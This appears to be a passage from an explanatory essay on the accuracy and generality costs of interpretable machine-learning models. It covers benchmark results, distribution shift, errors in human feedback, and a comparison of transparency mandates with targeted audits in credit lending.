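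Billa and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, testing 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They included no black box, so their results compare restrictions with one another but don't measure how much accuracy is lost overall by using an interpretable method instead of a black box. On the 137 datasets where the target was a number, the explainable boosting machine ranked first, though symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas, was not significantly behind. Linear models ranked near the bottom. On the 79 datasets with two classes, the boosting machine had a slight lead and the results of most other methods overlapped, so the choice of restriction made less difference. According to Billa and colleagues, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), an earlier comparison centred on additive models, provides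 strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

Some restrictions within one family of models barely reduce accuracy. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, was not significantly less accurate than ordinary linear regression. An algorithm that searches for optimal sparse trees was slightly less accurate than a standard tree learner. It produced much smaller trees but took about a hundred times as long to train.

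Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but compared less well with other methods as the datasets grew. Its formulas stayed short, and giving it more time did not help. Billa and colleagues suspect that its bias toward short formulas was too strong for large datasets, which would make the shortfall an approximation error.

### A moving standard for the free learner

Boosted trees are no longer always the strongest competitor. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. On 49 classification datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, scored 0.828 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.010 to 0.047). *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a newer version of TabPFN beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 loan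 default datasets. Comparisons that use boosted trees as the unrestricted learner may therefore understate how much accuracy a readable model loses.

Readable models are also improving. Singh, Tan and colleagues (*AGENTIC-IMODELS*, 2026) had AI coding agents invent new kinds of model and compared these models with 16 standard methods on 65 datasets. They ranked the methods by prediction error on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. They measured readability by giving a language model the printed description of a fitted model and asking it questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a certain input.

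Among the standard methods, TabPFN predicted best, with a rank of 0.16, but its description was enough to answer only 17% of the questions correctly. Descriptions of the most readable methods were enough to answer 66% to 69%, but those methods had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. One of the invented models had a rank of 0.19 and a description that was enough to answer 71%, so the trade-off among the standard methods was not a fixed limit.

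These results have several weaknesses as a measure of lost accuracy and generality. A large difference in rank can come from a tiny difference in error. Singh and colleagues ran the standard methods with their software's default settings, on at most 1,000 rows per dataset. A description that a language model can use may also be unreadable to a person.

Designers, not users, chose nearly all the restrictions in these benchmarks, including additive curves, short formulas and a six-level limit on Billa's trees. They had reason to choose forms that work on many datasets. A recruiter's request, however, can exclude the single most useful feature or add knowledge that no designer had, so an average gap from a benchmark does not predict how her request will affect accuracy.

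### Using a restricted model elsewhere

A standard benchmark takes its training and test cases from the same source, so measuring lost generality also requires comparing the unrestricted and restricted learners in a second setting. For example, a learner that shortlists applicants by whichever single feature best matches past decisions could be given the same task by a second company.

| Feature that the learner uses | Right at the first company | Right at the second company |
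|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agency (free choice) | 95% | 50% |
| Publications, after the recruiter forbids the agency | 90% | 90% |
| Doctorate, after she insists on her company's habit | 88% | 55% |

Forbidding the learner from using the agency lowers accuracy by five points at the first company but raises it by 40 at the second. Requiring it to use the doctorate instead of publications lowers accuracy by only two points at the first company but by 35 at the second. A test at the first company alone would therefore make the harmful doctorate request look better than the useful agency request.

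Experiments with planted spurious features support the first half of this example. Ross and colleagues restored accuracy on digits by penalising the model for using the grey squares, although Dembinsky and colleagues found much smaller gains with similar penalties. Rudin mentions a real case in which a neural network for X-rays relied on the word "portable" in the image instead of the medical content. Removing such a clue should help the network in a hospital that labels its images differently.

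*Editable XAI* comes closest to testing people's own restrictions under changed conditions. When participants edited the model by hand, it became less accurate on its original kind of data and more accurate on the kind that a guideline rule was based on. But the researchers had taught participants that rule beforehand, so the study doesn't show how well people's existing knowledge carries over to new conditions.

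It also doesn't measure what a second user would lose by taking over an edited model, because each participant worked with their own. LIMEADE doesn't measure this either, because its users gave advice about their own reading. Kirchner's contractors could check solutions written for a small model, which is some evidence that readability can carry over to a new audience, but nobody had tailored those solutions to a particular person.

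### When a simple model travels badly

A simple model can be less general than a complex one even if neither uses a spurious feature. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) describes a company that sells a hospital a tool for predicting disease from blood pressure and heart conditions. Suppose the risk is 5% for patients with neither problem, high blood pressure adds 10 percentage points, and a heart condition adds 20. Among the company's patients, 60% of those with high blood pressure have a heart condition, compared with 20% of the others.

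A model restricted to blood pressure predicts a risk of 27% for patients with high blood pressure and 9% for the rest. In the hospital, 40% of each group has a heart condition, so the correct figures are 23% and 13%. The simple model's predictions include part of the effect of the missing feature, heart condition, but the amount is correct only for the company's patients. A model that uses both features predicts correctly for both the company's and the hospital's patients.

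This advantage requires that the same symptoms imply the same risk everywhere, and that the company has enough patients of every kind. With little data, the complex model's estimation error may outweigh the advantage. If a symptom implies different risks at different hospitals, as with a spurious feature, extra flexibility can do harm.

Billa and colleagues also tested their methods under changed conditions. For number prediction, they trained on three quarters of the range of answers and tested on the remaining quarter. The methods ranked much the same as before, except that decision trees and lasso regression with polynomial terms fell. Ordinary lasso tended to hold up better. The comparison included no black-box model, so these tests don't show whether interpretable models are more robust than opaque ones.

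### Mistakes, disagreements and repeated work

Some feedback is wrong. In Stumpf's email study, about one in five of the participants' objections to the program's choice of folder was a mistake. If mistakes are independent, ten corrections will all be correct only 9% of the time, so a learner that treats them as hard constraints will usually learn at least one mistake. A soft constraint helps only if the data contain examples that contradict the mistake.

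Experts may also contradict one another. If three recruiters each judge a factual question correctly 80% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. This benefit disappears if they all learned the same mistake from the same employer. Majority voting can also remove real differences between cases, as it did in the bird labels that Koh and colleagues used.

Voting doesn't settle disagreements about aims. A recruiter who wants researchers and one who wants salespeople can both be right about their own vacancies. If one makes a doctorate compulsory and the other forbids the learner to use it, no rule satisfies both hard constraints. Making the constraints soft may produce a compromise that serves neither recruiter, and training two separate models requires two sets of feedback. Daly's rule-editing experiments had no conflicting corrections, so they do not measure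 the effect of such disagreements.

Moving to a new task takes less work when the restriction came from a designer. Another county can run CORELS on its own records without asking anyone for feedback. By contrast, the pathologist who built a model by correcting a program's reasons spent about 120 working days on it, and a laboratory with different instruments or patients might have to repeat some of that work.

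Some kinds of feedback are easier to reuse than others. A ban on using postcodes applies to new applicants without further work, but new images need new outlines. At ten seconds each, outlining a fifth of 100,000 images takes 56 hours. Most of the suggestions in the email study did not depend on knowledge of Enron and might be useful at another company, but Stumpf and colleagues did not test this.

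### Transparent models or targeted audits

A regulator who disagrees with a company about what its model should do could require a model simple enough to read in full, or allow a complex model and inspect only certain aspects of it. Blattner and colleagues compare these policies in a mathematical model of a regulator and a lender.

The lender wants to minimise the squared error of his predictions. Let $f$ be the predictions he would choose freely and $f^P$ those the regulator would prefer. She can't take in a complex model, so she sees only the coefficients of a linear regression that approximates its predictions using a few variables $x_A$. She sets the values these coefficients must have. Blattner and colleagues assume that she knows the data as well as the lender does and that he must comply. He then follows her instructions for the part of the model she can see and chooses the rest himself.

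Under the other policy, the lender may use only a linear formula in a few variables $x_T$, all of whose coefficients she controls. If the two parties disagree about the right predictions, the audit is better for her exactly when

$$\min_{\beta}\, \mathbb E\big[(f - f^P - x_A'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\, \mathbb E\big[(f^P - x_T'\beta)^2\big]$$

The left side is the disagreement that remains after the audit, and the right side is the error left when a simple formula approximates the predictions she wants.

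Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two independent facts about a borrower, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the regulator wants $f^P = 3x_1 + 2x_2$. The lender agrees about $x_1$ but would give $x_2$ a larger coefficient. If a simple formula or an audit can cover only one variable, her losses are:

| Policy | Lender wants $3x_2$ | Lender wants $5x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula with $x_1$ | 4 | 4 |
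| Complex model, audit of $x_1$ | 1 | 9 |
| Complex model, audit of $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |

The variable $x_1$ is the more informative summary of what the regulator wants, but auditing it is useless because the two parties already agree about it. Blattner and colleagues prove more generally that the best audit uses the variables that best explain the disagreement, which may not be the ones that best explain the model. An employer worried about discrimination should therefore inspect the features most closely related to group membership.

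The policies were tested on about 300,000 American credit records with 518 variables. The complex models were boosted trees, and the simple ones were linear regressions on five variables. In one test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority applicants and others. The table gives the difference in approval rates and the prediction error on unseen borrowers.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Squared error |
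|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 | 0.103 |
| Complex, audit targeted at group differences | 0.04 | 0.103 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.114 |

With a targeted audit, the complex model was fairer by this measure and more accurate than either simple model. The lender's simple model had an error 18% higher than that of his unrestricted model.

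In another test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. Blattner and colleagues simulated the recession by assuming that all of a group of previously rejected applicants would default in it and none would in good times. They conclude that both parties prefer the audited complex models to any simple one. Their figures support this for the regulator but not for the lender, who gives good times a weight of 80%. For him, the reported errors average 0.131 with the targeted audit, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model and 0.123 with the simple model he would choose himself. He would therefore benefit from the audit only if the alternative were the regulator's simple model.

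The regulator can do better with the simple formula than with an audit if she and the lender disagree about combinations of variables. If the lender wants to add $e\,x_1x_2$ to her formula, an audit of either variable alone detects nothing, and her loss is $e^2$. The simple formula is better for her whenever $e$ is greater than 2. She may also audit the wrong variables or set the wrong coefficients, because she fails to identify the source of the disagreement or knows less about the data than the lender.

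Better simple models would also strengthen the case for transparency. People can read more capable models than a linear formula with five variables, and an additive model with curves might come much closer to the regulator's target. If Rudin is right about credit data, the right side of the inequality is close to zero for a good readable model, and even a small disagreement left after the audit makes transparency the better policy. A readable model also lets a rejected borrower see why the lender turned her down, a benefit that Blattner and colleagues leave out of their calculation.
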